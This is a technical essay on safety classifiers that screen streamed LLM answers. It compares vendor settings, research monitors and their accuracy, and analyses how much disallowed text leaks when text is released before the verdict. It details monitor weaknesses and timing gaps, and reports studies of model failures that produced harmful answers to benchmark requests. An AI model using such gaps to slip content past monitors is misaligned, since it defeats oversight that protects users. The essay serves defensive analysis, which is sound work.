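Anthropic's classifiers for streamed answers are always on, and its guide offers no setting to control whether text is released before or after the verdict. The guide is undated, but its sample code uses a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. When a classifier intervenes, the stream ends with `stop_reason` set to "refusal". Anthropic now also includes the policy category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation. As late as May 2026, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* told developers that refusals came with no message and that they had to write their own.

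The sample response in both versions contains the text "Hello.." followed by the refusal, so a refused response can include part of an answer. Neither version states whether the classifiers approve text before the service sends it. The sample would look the same if the service checked each piece before sending it and stopped at the first bad one, or if it sent text immediately and stopped when a verdict arrived.

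Anthropic's charge for output tokens up to the refusal doesn't show that it sent them either, because a company can charge for tokens it generates and never sends. Microsoft, for example, charges for tokens generated before filtering in both of its modes, including the one that withholds a block until it passes the filter.

Developers can easily overlook these refusals because the response arrives with the code for a successful request, so a monitoring system that counts only errors will miss it. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the refused turn before continuing the conversation, because Claude's API will otherwise keep refusing. Developers can instead set up an automatic retry on another Claude model.

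### What a default says about use

These guides describe the available settings but not how many customers use each one. A default is weak evidence of common practice because developers can change it, and an application can hold back text that the service has already sent.

Some evidence suggests that developers change the setting for speed. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a toolkit used to build AI applications, addresses complaints that text from Azure arrives slowly and in big chunks. These chunks are the blocks that Azure holds for checking. Some users reported fixing the problem by switching from the default to the Asynchronous Filter. The page does not give the number of users who switched or the purpose of their applications.

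The table sets out the documented behaviour of each service. "Check first" means that the verdict comes before release.

| Service | Default order | Other order available | Unit checked | After a bad verdict | Stated warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI (April 2026) | check first | release first | blocks of unstated size; signals within about 1,000 characters if releasing first | an error replaces the block, or the stream stops after the late signal | releasing first could show users harmful text |
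| Bedrock Guardrails (January 2026) | check first | release first | one or more chunks of unstated size | if releasing first, the filter blocks later chunks | chunks may be inappropriate until the scan ends; no masking |
| NeMo Guardrails (undated) | release first, once the developer enables streaming | check first | 200 tokens, plus 50 from the previous chunk | an error message ends the stream | if releasing first, the user already has the blocked tokens |
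| OpenAI API, with moderation scores (undated) | release first if the application shows the stream as it arrives | the application waits for the scores; OpenAI may delay some users' streams for its own checks | whole answer | the developer decides; no tokens if OpenAI's own check fails | partial answers are harder to evaluate |
| OpenAI's Guardrails library (undated) | check first, without streaming | release first, with streaming | whole answer by default; unstated with streaming | unstated | violating text may appear briefly |
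| Claude API (undated) | unstated | none listed | unstated | the stream ends with "refusal" | none about early release |

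## Judging an answer before it is finished

The settings that companies offer control when text is released relative to the safety verdict, but not how reliable that verdict is. A classifier that checks a streamed answer has to judge only the part generated so far, and the words that would show whether the answer is safe may not have been generated yet.

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer containing the phrase "how to overdose". A filter may stop the answer at "overdose", even if the answer is about preventing overdoses. Up to that word, a harmful answer and a helpful one can be identical. A classifier that reads only the prefix must return the same verdict on both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

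Suppose 100 answers begin with the same words and 30 of them later become disallowed. Stopping all 100 at that point blocks 70 harmless answers, while letting them all continue leaves 30 disallowed answers for a later check to catch. A faster classifier would not remove this tradeoff, because only more text can separate the two groups. Most of the classifiers described here also take the user's prompt as input. The prompt makes some continuations more likely than others but does not determine which one the model will write.

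The permission check that Meltdown bypassed was late, but its result was not uncertain in this way. When the processor began to read, the permission bit already recorded whether the access was allowed.

### Three levels of judging

A response-level classifier judges the finished answer. A sentence-level classifier, such as SentGuard, judges the text so far each time a sentence ends. The chunk checks in NeMo Guardrails are similar, but a chunk can end mid-sentence. A token-level classifier returns a score or verdict after every token.

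Developers can also run a response-level classifier repeatedly on the answer as it grows, but this takes a lot of computation. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of this by Alibaba's Qwen Team, with a check every 32 tokens. A 600-token answer would need 19 checks. If each check starts again from the beginning, the classifier processes 6,072 tokens, about ten times the length of the answer. A token-level classifier that reuses its earlier computation processes each token once.

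Repeated checking also makes the classifier flag many more harmless answers. *From Judgment to Interference* tests a 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge complete answers. The model passed 93% of harmless answers when it read them whole, but only 63% when it judged every prefix, although it then caught 98% of the harmful ones. Unfinished text was unlike the text it had been trained on. Each additional check is also another chance for a mistake, and a token-level classifier checks a 600-token answer 600 times.

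The opposite error is a miss, a disallowed answer that the classifier never flags. Researchers usually report recall, the share of disallowed answers that the classifier catches, and precision, the share of flagged answers that are disallowed. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A classifier with 90% precision and 90% recall has an F1 of 90%, but so does one with 82% precision and 99.7% recall, which raises about twice as many false alarms on the same answers. F1 alone therefore does not show which error a classifier tends to make, and it also does not show when the classifier stopped the answer.

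A classifier can judge individual tokens but learn from labels on longer pieces of text, which is common because tokens are hard to label. The Qwen Team noted that annotators often disagree about individual tokens, so for a timing test it asked them to mark the first unsafe sentence instead.

### Finding where the harmful text begins

*From Judgment to Interference* proposes the Streaming Content Monitor, a classifier that reads the prompt and the answer so far and scores the newest token. It was trained on about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers. A language model first labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. The researchers then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful, and other words, such as prepositions, as harmless. A harmful label therefore means only that a word carries some of the content of a harmful sentence. About a third of the words in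 the harmful answers were labelled harmful.

During training, a second scorer judges the complete answer, and the system penalizes disagreement between it and the token scorer. If *h* is the estimated probability that the whole answer is harmful and *t* is the highest score of any token, their agreement is 1 − *h* + *h* × *t*. When *h* is 0.9 and *t* is 0.1, the agreement is only 0.19, because the answer looks harmful but none of its tokens do. When *t* is also 0.9, the agreement rises to 0.91. This teaches the token scorer something about complete answers, although it later receives only prefixes. The researchers remove the second scorer after training.

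The monitor stops an answer once it has counted *k* harmful tokens, which do not have to be consecutive. A service can choose *k*. As the researchers increased it, precision rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall fell from about 99% to 91%. The monitor raised fewer false alarms but missed more harmful answers.

With *k* chosen on separate validation data, the 7-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 97.5, averaged over harmful and harmless answers. The response-level model of the same size scored 78.6 when it judged prefixes. On average, the monitor stopped a harmful answer after reading 18% of it. It caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%.

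Harmful answers in the dataset average about 416 words, so 18% of a typical one is roughly 75 words. How much of that text is harmful depends on where the harmful part starts. If it starts 2% of the way through, the user has already received some harmful text when the monitor stops the answer at 18%. A monitor that stops there when the harmful part would have started at 40% has acted before anything harmful appeared, either for a good reason or by luck.

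The Qwen Team trained its token-level classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream, to find the boundary itself. It worked out the training labels as follows:

1. Cut a harmful answer off after a given token and have several language models continue it in different ways.
2. Run a response-level classifier on the completed versions. The token is a candidate if at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial.
3. Ask a large language model whether the prefix is already unsafe, without guessing what comes next.
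4. Take the first token that passes both tests as the boundary, and give it and every later token the label of the whole answer.

Without the third step, the labels would mark some innocent prefixes as unsafe only because a model might continue them in a harmful way.

Qwen3Guard-Stream labels each token as safe, controversial or unsafe, and a service can treat controversial text as safe or unsafe. The classifier flags an answer only after two consecutive tokens labelled unsafe or controversial, so that a single odd token doesn't trigger it. On the Qwen Team's benchmarks, it scored about two F1 points below the response-level version, which reads the complete text.

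The timing test used 813 unsafe answers. In nearly 86% of them, the first token that Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged was in the sentence the annotators had marked. The classifier did worse on another 569 samples that included the model's reasoning, the text that some models write before they answer. It detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of those samples.

### Forecasting the rest of the answer

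Kavumba and colleagues' StreamGuard classifier predicts how harmful the complete answer is likely to be. If a prefix introduces instructions for building a bomb but does not contain any yet, a classifier trained to find where harmful text begins may correctly call the prefix safe. StreamGuard should still give it a high score, because most continuations would be harmful.

The value it tries to predict is

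V(*x*, *y*) = E[O(*x*, *y* + *z*)]

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the prefix and *z* is a possible continuation. O is the score, from 0 to 1, that a response-level classifier gives to the completed answer, and E is the average over continuations. To estimate this average for training, Kavumba and colleagues had four language models write four continuations each. If 12 of the 16 completed answers scored 1 and the other four scored 0, the target for that prefix would be 0.75. The last token of each training answer instead received the answer's actual label.

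A forecast like this measures the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. A perfect forecaster would return 0.3 for the opening that leads to a disallowed answer 30 times in 100, and someone would still have to decide whether that is high enough to stop the answer.

Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on the same 813 unsafe answers, using the rule of two consecutive flags. They counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence. They measured false alarms separately, on harmless answers worded like unsafe ones. The table compares the versions with 8 billion parameters. For the last two rows, the training target was the highest or lowest of the 16 scores instead of their average.

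| Classifier | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, trained on the highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, trained on the lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

The standard version of StreamGuard flagged about 753 answers on time and 20 late, and missed 40. Training on the highest score made the classifier catch more answers in time but raise 50% more false alarms. Training on the lowest score had the opposite effect.

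The timing test does not penalize stopping too soon. Every answer in it is unsafe, and a flag before the marked sentence counts as on time, so a classifier that stopped everything at the second token would get a perfect score. This is why the false-alarm column matters. In 91% of the answers, the marked sentence is the first one, so the test contains few answers that start well and turn harmful later. An on-time flag may also come at the end of an unsafe sentence, by which point a service that releases text before the verdict has already sent most of that sentence.

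The classifiers in this comparison took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The hypothetical model from earlier writes a token every 20 milliseconds, so a verdict would be ready before the next token. With a classifier this fast, almost all of the exposure comes from the text it needs to process before it detects the problem.

Anthropic's output classifier makes a similar forecast. After each token, it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system can stop the answer as soon as the estimate passes a threshold (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). Kavumba and colleagues explain that its training gives each prefix the label of the full answer, so the innocent opening of a harmful answer counts as harmful. In principle, this can teach the classifier the same thing as StreamGuard's method. If 30 of 100 training answers with the same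 opening are harmful, the best prediction for that opening is 0.3. But few long prefixes occur more than once, so most have only one label, which is a much rougher guide than StreamGuard's average over 16 continuations.

Sharma and colleagues reported that the system, which also includes a prompt classifier, increased refusals in Anthropic's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

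### Stopping too early

A classifier that stops a harmful answer before the harmful part protects the user better. But it may have stopped the answer only because of an alarming word, in which case it will also stop harmless answers that contain such words.

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in 300 answers in which the unsafe part was easy to locate. Human annotators marked the unsafe tokens, and the researchers compared the first marked token with the point where each classifier intervened. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor both tended to intervene before the first marked token. The researchers believe this happens because training on token labels teaches classifiers to react to keywords.

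This seems to conflict with the Qwen Team's result, in which most first flags fell in the marked sentence, but a classifier can rarely flag an answer before that sentence if it usually comes first. Fang and colleagues also measured position by token, which shows early stops within a sentence.

Their result does not prove that the two classifiers react to keywords. All 300 answers contained unsafe text, so a classifier that correctly predicted that text would also have stopped early. The comparison uses overall distributions of stopping points and does not show how many answers each classifier stopped before the first unsafe token. Fang and colleagues do show individual examples in which Qwen3Guard-Stream reacts to words too soon. Harmless answers are a better test, because stopping one is always a mistake.

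NExT-Guard, the researchers' own classifier, needs no labels for individual tokens. It uses the internal state of an existing response-level classifier, which changes as that classifier reads each token. A sparse autoencoder splits this state into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. The researchers compare how strongly each feature responds to safe and unsafe samples, and keep the features that best distinguish the two, typically 32. At every token, NExT-Guard adds up the weighted responses of these features and stops the answer when the total passes a threshold.

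Fang and colleagues report that NExT-Guard's stopping points closely follow the annotators' marks, and that its F1 averages 84.3 on three sets of answers, compared with 77.0 for the best streaming rival. Nearly all of that lead comes from one dataset, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and no streaming rival exceeded 63.7. On another, NExT-Guard scored 81.2 and the best rival scored 84.6.

A later comparison ranked the classifiers very differently. *PGuard* (2026), from another team at Alibaba, reports an average F1 of 63.4 for NExT-Guard on eight sets of answers, against 83.0 for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 78.2 for the Streaming Content Monitor. The team ran NExT-Guard on a general language model instead of a safety classifier and had to choose the threshold itself, because there were no official settings. These classifiers' results evidently depend heavily on the setup and the choice of tests, and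 each team has reported good results for its own design.

Wang and colleagues tested classifiers on sensitive but harmless requests, where a false alarm is easy to identify. With answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream led to wrongful refusals in an average of 28.4% of cases across four benchmarks. The largest version did so in 11.4%. The benchmarks deliberately collect difficult cases, so these rates would greatly overestimate wrongful refusals in ordinary conversations, but they support the suspicion that some token-level classifiers react too strongly to sensitive words.

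When the token-level classifier in FreoStream, a system by Wang and colleagues, flags a token, another copy of the model summarizes how the answer will probably continue. That copy then reasons about the prefix and the predicted continuation together and gives a verdict. FreoStream stops the answer only if the classifier and the copy both return "unsafe".

To train the second model, Wang and colleagues cut answers off at random points and had GPT-4o predict the rest. Another model compared each prediction with the actual continuation, and the researchers discarded poor matches. FreoStream reduced the rate of wrongful refusals from 28.4% to 7.2%. Without the second model, the rate was 28.7%, so that model accounts for essentially all of the improvement. A separate change to the first classifier's training helped it detect harmful answers to disguised requests, reducing the share that got through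 from 17.2% to 12.5%.

FreoStream's second opinion avoids many wrongful stops, but it delays correct ones because the model has to write out its prediction and reasoning. FreoStream lets the answer continue in the meantime. If the second opinion took two seconds, the invented model would write another 100 tokens before the verdict, and the service would have to either hold them back or risk sending disallowed text.

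### Using the model's own internal state

The classifiers described so far process the answer separately from the model that writes it. That model has already computed a detailed internal representation of the text to choose the next token. A safety check can reuse this representation and avoid much of the duplicated work.

PGuard attaches a small classifier to a language model without changing the model. The classifier reads the internal state of several of the model's layers, gives each layer a weight that can change from token to token, and calculates the risk in a range of categories. It does this in the same pass that computes the next token. People or programs divided the training answers into segments and labelled each one, and PGuard learned from selected positions near the end of each segment.

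One version of PGuard judges each position separately, while two others also carry forward a summary of the earlier text. On a 9-billion-parameter model, adding this summary raised the average F1 on answers from 79.5 to as much as 86.0. Qwen3Guard's response-level version, which reads the complete answer, scored 86.6 in the same tests. On a 122-billion-parameter model, PGuard added between 0.82% and 2.26% to the total response time.

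Of the unsafe answers that PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of their tokens. This figure excludes the unsafe answers it missed. It also measures from the start of the answer, not from the first unsafe word, so it does not distinguish timely stops from premature ones.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, also use the internal state of the model, but they start from labels for whole answers. In the first round of training, every token in a harmful answer has a target of 1, including its harmless opening. After each round, the system looks at where its own risk estimate rose and uses this to adjust the targets. The new target for a token is

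*q* = β + (1 − β) × *c*

where *c* is the share of the total rise that had occurred by that token in the previous round. β starts at 1 and falls to 0 over the five rounds. If 20% of the rise had occurred by token 50 and β is 0.5, the target for that token is 0.6. In one training example, the average target for the first quarter of the answer fell from 1 in the first round to 0.064 in the last.

Wei and colleagues tested these targets on 533 harmful and 467 harmless answers. When they kept the target at 1 throughout, the classifier missed 10 harmful answers and flagged 137 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 29%. With the adjusted targets, it missed 31 harmful answers and flagged 38 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 8%.

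ADTGuard checks each token before releasing it. If a token fails, the system withholds it and ends the answer. The checks added 2.33 milliseconds per token in a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, so a 1,024-token answer took 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3. Blocking checks can therefore be much less disruptive than in the earlier examples, where the service held text back until it had collected 50 tokens and then checked them for 0.3 seconds.

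Even so, a user can receive disallowed text. Suppose the disallowed part of an answer starts at token 101, as in the running example, but the classifier does not recognize it until token 141. ADTGuard would withhold token 141 and everything after it, but the user would already have 40 disallowed tokens, each of which passed its check before the service released it. Wei and colleagues point out that their main accuracy measure does not measure this delay, because it counts an answer as detected wherever the first alarm occurs.

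Anthropic has also moved part of its screening into the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describes a system in which classifiers that need little computation screen all traffic and pass only suspicious conversations to one that needs more. Some of the classifiers are linear probes, which calculate a weighted sum of the values in the model's internal state. The system judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it, whereas its predecessor examined the answer alone. Cunningham and colleagues report that the system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It needs about one-fortieth of the computation that a single large classifier would need to examine every conversation.

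### False alarms in ordinary traffic

Most conversations are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more wrongful stops than correct ones. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is disallowed, and a classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 2.5% of harmless answers. In a million answers, it would correctly stop 950 and wrongly stop 24,975, so about 96% of the answers it stopped would be harmless. If the false-alarm rate were 0.05%, it would wrongly stop about 500.

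Both rates are realistic. The versions of *PGuard* stopped an average of 2.3% to 2.8% of answers on collections of harmless conversations, roughly the same as the separate classifiers in that comparison. Anthropic reports the lower rate for its newer system, which concentrates on a few severe dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons. PGuard covers 29 categories, ranging from general content safety to cyberattacks. A classifier with a narrower task has fewer harmless topics to confuse with harmful ones, so the difference does not show that Anthropic's design is better.

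A service can reduce wrongful stops by raising the threshold or by requiring more flagged tokens before it acts. Either change also delays some correct stops. If the service sends each token as soon as the model writes it, the user receives every extra token the classifier needs as evidence.

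## How much disallowed text gets out, and why

Some disallowed text would get out even if the service waited for every verdict, so the leakage caused by releasing text before the verdict has to be measured separately.

### Three causes

Disallowed text can reach the user in three ways:

- The service sends text before the check on it has finished, and the verdict turns out to be "disallowed". A is the number of disallowed tokens that get out this way.
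- The check finishes but passes the text, because nothing in it reveals the problem yet. D is the number of disallowed tokens the classifier passes before later text gives the answer away.
- The classifier never flags the answer, so the user receives all of its disallowed text. This happens to a share *m* of disallowed answers, and each of them contains T disallowed tokens.

The earlier ADTGuard example shows the difference between A and D. The disallowed passage started at token 101, but the classifier did not recognize it until token 141, so D is 40. If the service sent text immediately and the verdict took 0.3 seconds, the model would write 15 more tokens in the meantime. The user would also receive tokens 141 to 156, so A would be 16.

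When A, D and T are averages, the mean leakage per disallowed answer is

(1 − *m*)(A + D) + *m*T

The first part covers answers that the filter flags, and the second covers its misses. Misses include answers that the filter never checks, such as those that Microsoft's service completes when the filter is down.

A blocking check reduces A to zero. If the classifier receives the same text as before, D, *m* and T stay the same, so the mean falls by (1 − *m*)A, which is the leakage that the ordering causes.

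### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, except for the chunk size, which is the default in NeMo Guardrails. The service sends each 200-token chunk before checking it. The number of disallowed tokens sent before the verdict ranges from 200, if the disallowed passage starts at the chunk's first token, to one, if it starts at the last. If the passage is equally likely to start anywhere in the chunk, A is about 100. Suppose each disallowed answer contains 400 disallowed tokens.

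| Share missed (*m*) | A | D | Mean leakage, release first | Mean leakage, check first | Share caused by ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 130 | 40 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 250 | 200 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 220 | 130 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 200 | 0 | 220 | 40 | 82% |

In the first row, nine out of ten disallowed answers leak 100 tokens each and the tenth leaks 400, for a total of 1,300 tokens, or an average of 130 per answer. Ordering accounts for 90 of those 130 tokens.

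In the second row, the filter misses half of the disallowed answers, so waiting for the verdict removes only a fifth of the leakage. When A is 100, T is 400 and D is zero, ordering causes most of the leakage only if the filter misses fewer than one in five disallowed answers. In the third row, the filter misses few answers but needs another 100 tokens to detect the problem, so ordering again causes less than half of the leakage.

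The last row drops the assumption that the passage can start anywhere. If most disallowed passages start in the first sentence, as they did in the timing test Kavumba and colleagues used, A is closer to a whole chunk than to half of one, and ordering matters more.

A also depends on how often the service checks. If text keeps going out during the check, A is about half the number of tokens between checks, plus the tokens the model writes before the verdict arrives. With a check every 50 tokens and a verdict after 0.3 seconds, A is 25 plus 15, or 40 tokens. *PGuard* scored answers every ten tokens in its accuracy tests, so at most nine more tokens followed any token before the next score. With an A of about 5, ordering would cause only about a tenth of the leakage in the first row's example, even though the service would still release text before the verdict.

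### Realistic values

Each of these quantities varies widely between classifiers and between collections of answers. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several classifiers on the same set of unsafe answers. Their own sentence-level classifier, SentGuard, flagged 94% of the answers within six sentences, Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 67%, and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged 48%. The classifiers may have flagged some of the remaining answers later, so *m* was at most 6%, 33% and 52%. Both values of *m* in the worked example are therefore plausible.

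The same tests give an idea of D and T. Across five sets of answers, SentGuard read between 5% and 27% of an unsafe answer on average before flagging it, which spared the model another 64 to 451 tokens of writing. These figures imply that in each set it read roughly 20 tokens per unsafe answer, or about two sentences. Some of those tokens may have been harmless, and the service would have held back the last sentence, so D was probably below 20.

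The figures also imply that answers averaged about 90 tokens in one set and about 470 in another. A 90-token answer fits inside a single 200-token chunk. A service that releases first would send all of it before the first check, so the user would receive the same text whether or not the filter flagged it. A blocking check would stop every answer the filter flagged. If D is zero, the share of leakage caused by ordering is then 1 − *m*, which is 90% for a filter that misses a tenth of such answers and 50% for one that misses half.

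Part of D depends on *k*, the number of harmful tokens that the Streaming Content Monitor counts before it stops an answer, which the service can choose. A higher *k* increases both D and *m*. *From Judgment to Interference* recommends a small *k* for filtering children's content and a compromise value for customer service, where false alarms annoy users.

Services can also have a second classifier review what the first one flags, an arrangement that *PGuard* tests. This reduces false alarms but cannot reduce *m*, because the second classifier never sees the answers that the first one missed. If the service keeps sending text during the review, A also increases.

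### What the "Hey Jude" log measures

Microsoft's "Hey Jude" log is a real example of A. The two verdict messages about the song cover positions 65 to 1,056, and the answer appears to begin at position 65.

In both messages, check_offset, which marks how far the filter has checked, is still 65. The filter had not cleared any of the answer when it flagged the song, so none of the 991 characters belongs to D. At about four characters per token, A is roughly 250 tokens, or slightly less without the 11 words that Microsoft allows.

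This is one sample log, not an average, and the song starts with the first word of the answer. Microsoft describes the positions as "low-granularity", so the matching text may be shorter than the range. The log doesn't show how much of the song the filter needs to detect a match. If it needs several hundred characters, a blocking check on smaller blocks would also have released the opening lines, and some of the 250 tokens would count towards D.

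In Microsoft's other sample log, the answer to "What is color?" is 527 characters long, and the last verdict message arrives after the message that marks the end of the answer. If that last verdict had reported a problem, the user would already have had the whole answer. With an answer this short, an asynchronous filter may give its verdict no sooner than a check on the finished text would, and A can be as large as T.

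### What published tests have compared

No published study appears to measure how much text leaks when the same classifier runs in both blocking and asynchronous modes, and the closest comparisons measure time instead.

Yu and colleagues replayed test answers averaging 160 tokens and 16 sentences, and simulated three ways of running SentGuard, which takes 36 milliseconds per check. Checking once after the whole answer added 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model to check every sentence added 576 milliseconds. Letting the model write the next sentence while SentGuard checked the previous one added 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. They call this last arrangement asynchronous because the check overlaps with the writing. But the service holds each sentence until it passes, so the check is blocking in the terms used here. A is zero in both sentence-level arrangements, so comparing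 them can't show how much text leaks.

*Word Salad Chopper* (2025) also compares two ways of running one classifier, a detector of useless repetition in a model's reasoning. Making the model wait for the detector added at most about 0.4% to the running time, while running the two in parallel added almost nothing. The test had no disallowed text to count, because repetition isn't a safety problem.

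Researchers could measure leakage without a live service, because a classifier gives the same verdict on the same prefix whether or not the user has already seen it. They would need to run the classifier only once over a set of answers in which human annotators had marked where the disallowed text starts. From the positions of the marks and flags, they could calculate what the user would have received if the text were released before or after the check, for any chunk size and writing speed. Fang and colleagues recorded both positions for 300 answers, although they used them to study whether classifiers stop too early. If a classifier flags an answer well before the first disallowed token, the user receives no disallowed text in either order.

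### When a model reasons about safety while it answers

*Asynchronous Reasoning* (Yakushev, Babina and colleagues, 2025) compares safety results when a model answers after reasoning and when it answers while reasoning. The model's own reasoning takes the place of a separate classifier. Many models write private reasoning before they answer, which can keep the user waiting for minutes. In the paper's system, the model writes its reasoning and its answer as two simultaneous streams, each of which can read the other's latest tokens. After each paragraph of reasoning, or after 20 tokens if that comes sooner, the system asks the model whether its thoughts are enough to write the next part of the answer. If the model is more likely to reply "no" than "yes", the answer pauses while the reasoning continues.

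In the safety test, Qwen3-32B received 200 harmful requests from the standard HarmBench collection. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted only those with harmful instructions that someone could act on. In some runs, Qwen3-32B was also told to check whether the request was safe before answering.

| Arrangement | Harmful answers | Median wait for the first word |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 6.5% | 0.1 s |
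| Reasoning first | 12.5% | 41.3 s |
| Reasoning first, with the safety instruction | 0% | 32.3 s |
| Reasoning alongside the answer | 10% | not reported |
| Reasoning alongside, with the safety instruction | 0.5% | 22.2 s |

With the safety instruction, the two orders differ by one answer in 200, which could easily be chance. In the single failure, the reasoning explained the danger in an educational way and the answer turned that explanation into instructions, so timing wasn't the cause.

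This result is weak evidence that a model can safely answer before its check is complete, because the model was instructed to wait. In that version, the system also used its regular question to ask whether the safety check was finished, and the answer was supposed to pause until it was. Half of the users would have waited more than 22 seconds for the first word. This resembles a blocking check, except that the model decides when the check is complete.

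The version without the safety instruction provides more evidence about how the order of the answer and the safety verdict matters. Yakushev and colleagues classified 19 of its failures. In one, which they call a "race condition", the model started a helpful answer immediately and harmful text went out before its reasoning concluded that the request was unsafe. An asynchronous filter leaks in the same way. In five other failures, the answer again turned an educational explanation into instructions.

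The remaining 13 failures were labeled "context leakage". While assessing the danger, the model recalled technical details in its private reasoning, and the answer then used them. Order may have contributed to these failures too, because if the model had finished reasoning first, the answer could have drawn on the conclusion as well as the details. Depending on how one classifies these cases, order contributed to between one and 14 of the 19 failures.

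Reasoning alongside the answer nevertheless produced slightly fewer harmful answers than reasoning first. On AdvBench, a second collection with 520 requests, the rates were 1.15% and 3.27% respectively. If answering early did cause some harmful answers, other differences between the two arrangements more than offset them. The scoring may also miss some early leaks, because an answer that starts badly and then stops may not contain usable instructions.

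Yakushev and colleagues still regard race conditions as an inherent risk of their design. For sensitive uses, they suggest giving the safety reasoning a head start. They also recommend separate output filters and a way to stop the answer immediately.

### Tokens are a poor measure of harm

These calculations treat every disallowed token as equally harmful. But one line containing someone's home address may do more damage than a page of song lyrics, and dangerous instructions may be useless without one particular step.

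In the first row of the worked example, the filter misses one answer in ten. Suppose all the harm in a 400-token disallowed passage comes from one short line. If the line is at the very start, a service that releases first always leaks it, while a service that checks first leaks it only when the filter misses the answer, so ordering causes 90% of the harm. If the line is at the very end, both services leak it only when the filter misses the answer, so ordering causes none of the harm. By token count, ordering causes 69% of the leakage in both cases.

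## Withholding unchecked text and taking back text already shown

A service can keep flagged text from the user by holding each piece until its verdict arrives. It can instead send text immediately and remove it from the screen if the verdict is bad, but by then the user may have read or copied it.

### Output that a system cannot undo

Engineers faced a similar choice in distributed systems, which are programs that run on several connected computers. Such a system saves its state from time to time, and after a crash it returns to a saved state and repeats the lost work. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* that the computers have to return to saved states consistently. If one returns to a point before it sent a message, the computer that received the message must go back too.

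A system can return to an earlier state after a crash, but it cannot undo output it has already sent. A printer, for example, cannot unprint a character. Suppose a cash machine pays out $100 and the bank's system crashes before saving the withdrawal. When the system restarts from an earlier state, it shows the old balance, but the customer still has the money. To prevent this, the system must make sure it can recover the state that produced an output before it sends that output. Engineers call this the output commit problem. The precaution can delay output, and Elnozahy and colleagues count the time between the system issuing an output and releasing it as part of the overhead.

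A system can continue other work while it withholds output. *Speculative Execution in a Distributed File System* (Nightingale, Chen and Flinn, 2005) presented Speculator, which lets Linux programs carry on with a guess instead of waiting for a remote computer to finish an operation. Programs can pass each other results that depend on the guess, which Speculator tracks, but they can't write to the screen or send network messages until the guess proves correct. *Distributed Speculative Execution for Resilient Cloud Applications* (2024) proposes a similar rule for cloud programs that would otherwise stop often to save their state. The programs continue without waiting, but the system delays any result visible to outsiders until it has saved the state.

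A service that streams answers can follow the same rule. It can discard text in its own memory without the user knowing, but it can't undo sending text to the user's device, just as the bank can't undo dispensing money from the cash machine. One difference is that the bank's system can confirm that it has saved the withdrawal, whereas a classifier can wrongly return "allowed" for text that isn't allowed.

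### How much text to hold

A service can hold back the whole answer, a fixed-size chunk or a sentence until it has been checked. The table uses the invented model from earlier, which writes a 600-token answer at 50 tokens a second.

| Text held for each check | Time per check | Model writes during checks | First text arrives | Last text arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no check | – | 0.5 s | 12.5 s |
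| whole answer | 0.3 s | – | 12.8 s | 12.8 s |
| 50 tokens | 0.3 s | no | 1.8 s | 16.1 s |
| 50 tokens | 0.3 s | yes | 1.8 s | 12.8 s |
| 10 tokens | 0.3 s | yes | 1.0 s | 18.7 s |
| 10 tokens | 0.036 s | yes | 0.7 s | 12.5 s |

If the model keeps writing during the checks, holding 50 tokens at a time delays the end of the answer by only 0.3 seconds. With smaller pieces, the reader sees the first words sooner, but the classifier must be fast enough to keep up. The model writes 10 tokens in 0.2 seconds, so a classifier that needs 0.3 seconds per check falls another 0.1 seconds behind with each piece and is more than six seconds late by the end of the answer. The service could avoid this by running several checks at once or by using larger pieces.

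The classifier is also more likely to pass the harmless opening of a disallowed passage when it checks smaller pieces, and the only way to rule this out is to withhold the whole answer until the classifier has checked it.

### SentGuard's waiting buffer

SentGuard, the sentence-level classifier, works with a "waiting buffer" that keeps the user about one sentence behind the model:

1. The model writes into the buffer, where the user cannot see the text, until a sentence ends.
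2. SentGuard reads the prompt and the answer up to that point, and labels it safe, uncertain or unsafe. The model writes the next sentence in the meantime.
3. If the label is "safe", the service shows the checked sentence. If it is "unsafe", the service stops, and neither that sentence nor the unfinished one reaches the user.

Yu and colleagues' software treats every comma, full stop, question mark and exclamation mark as the end of a sentence, even in decimals and abbreviations. This is why the sentences in their timing test averaged only 10 tokens.

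In the timing test described earlier, this overlap hid almost all the checking time at speeds up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes 10 tokens in about 31 milliseconds, but a check takes 36, so the checks start to fall behind. Even then, the total delay for a 160-token answer in the simulation was only about a tenth of a second.

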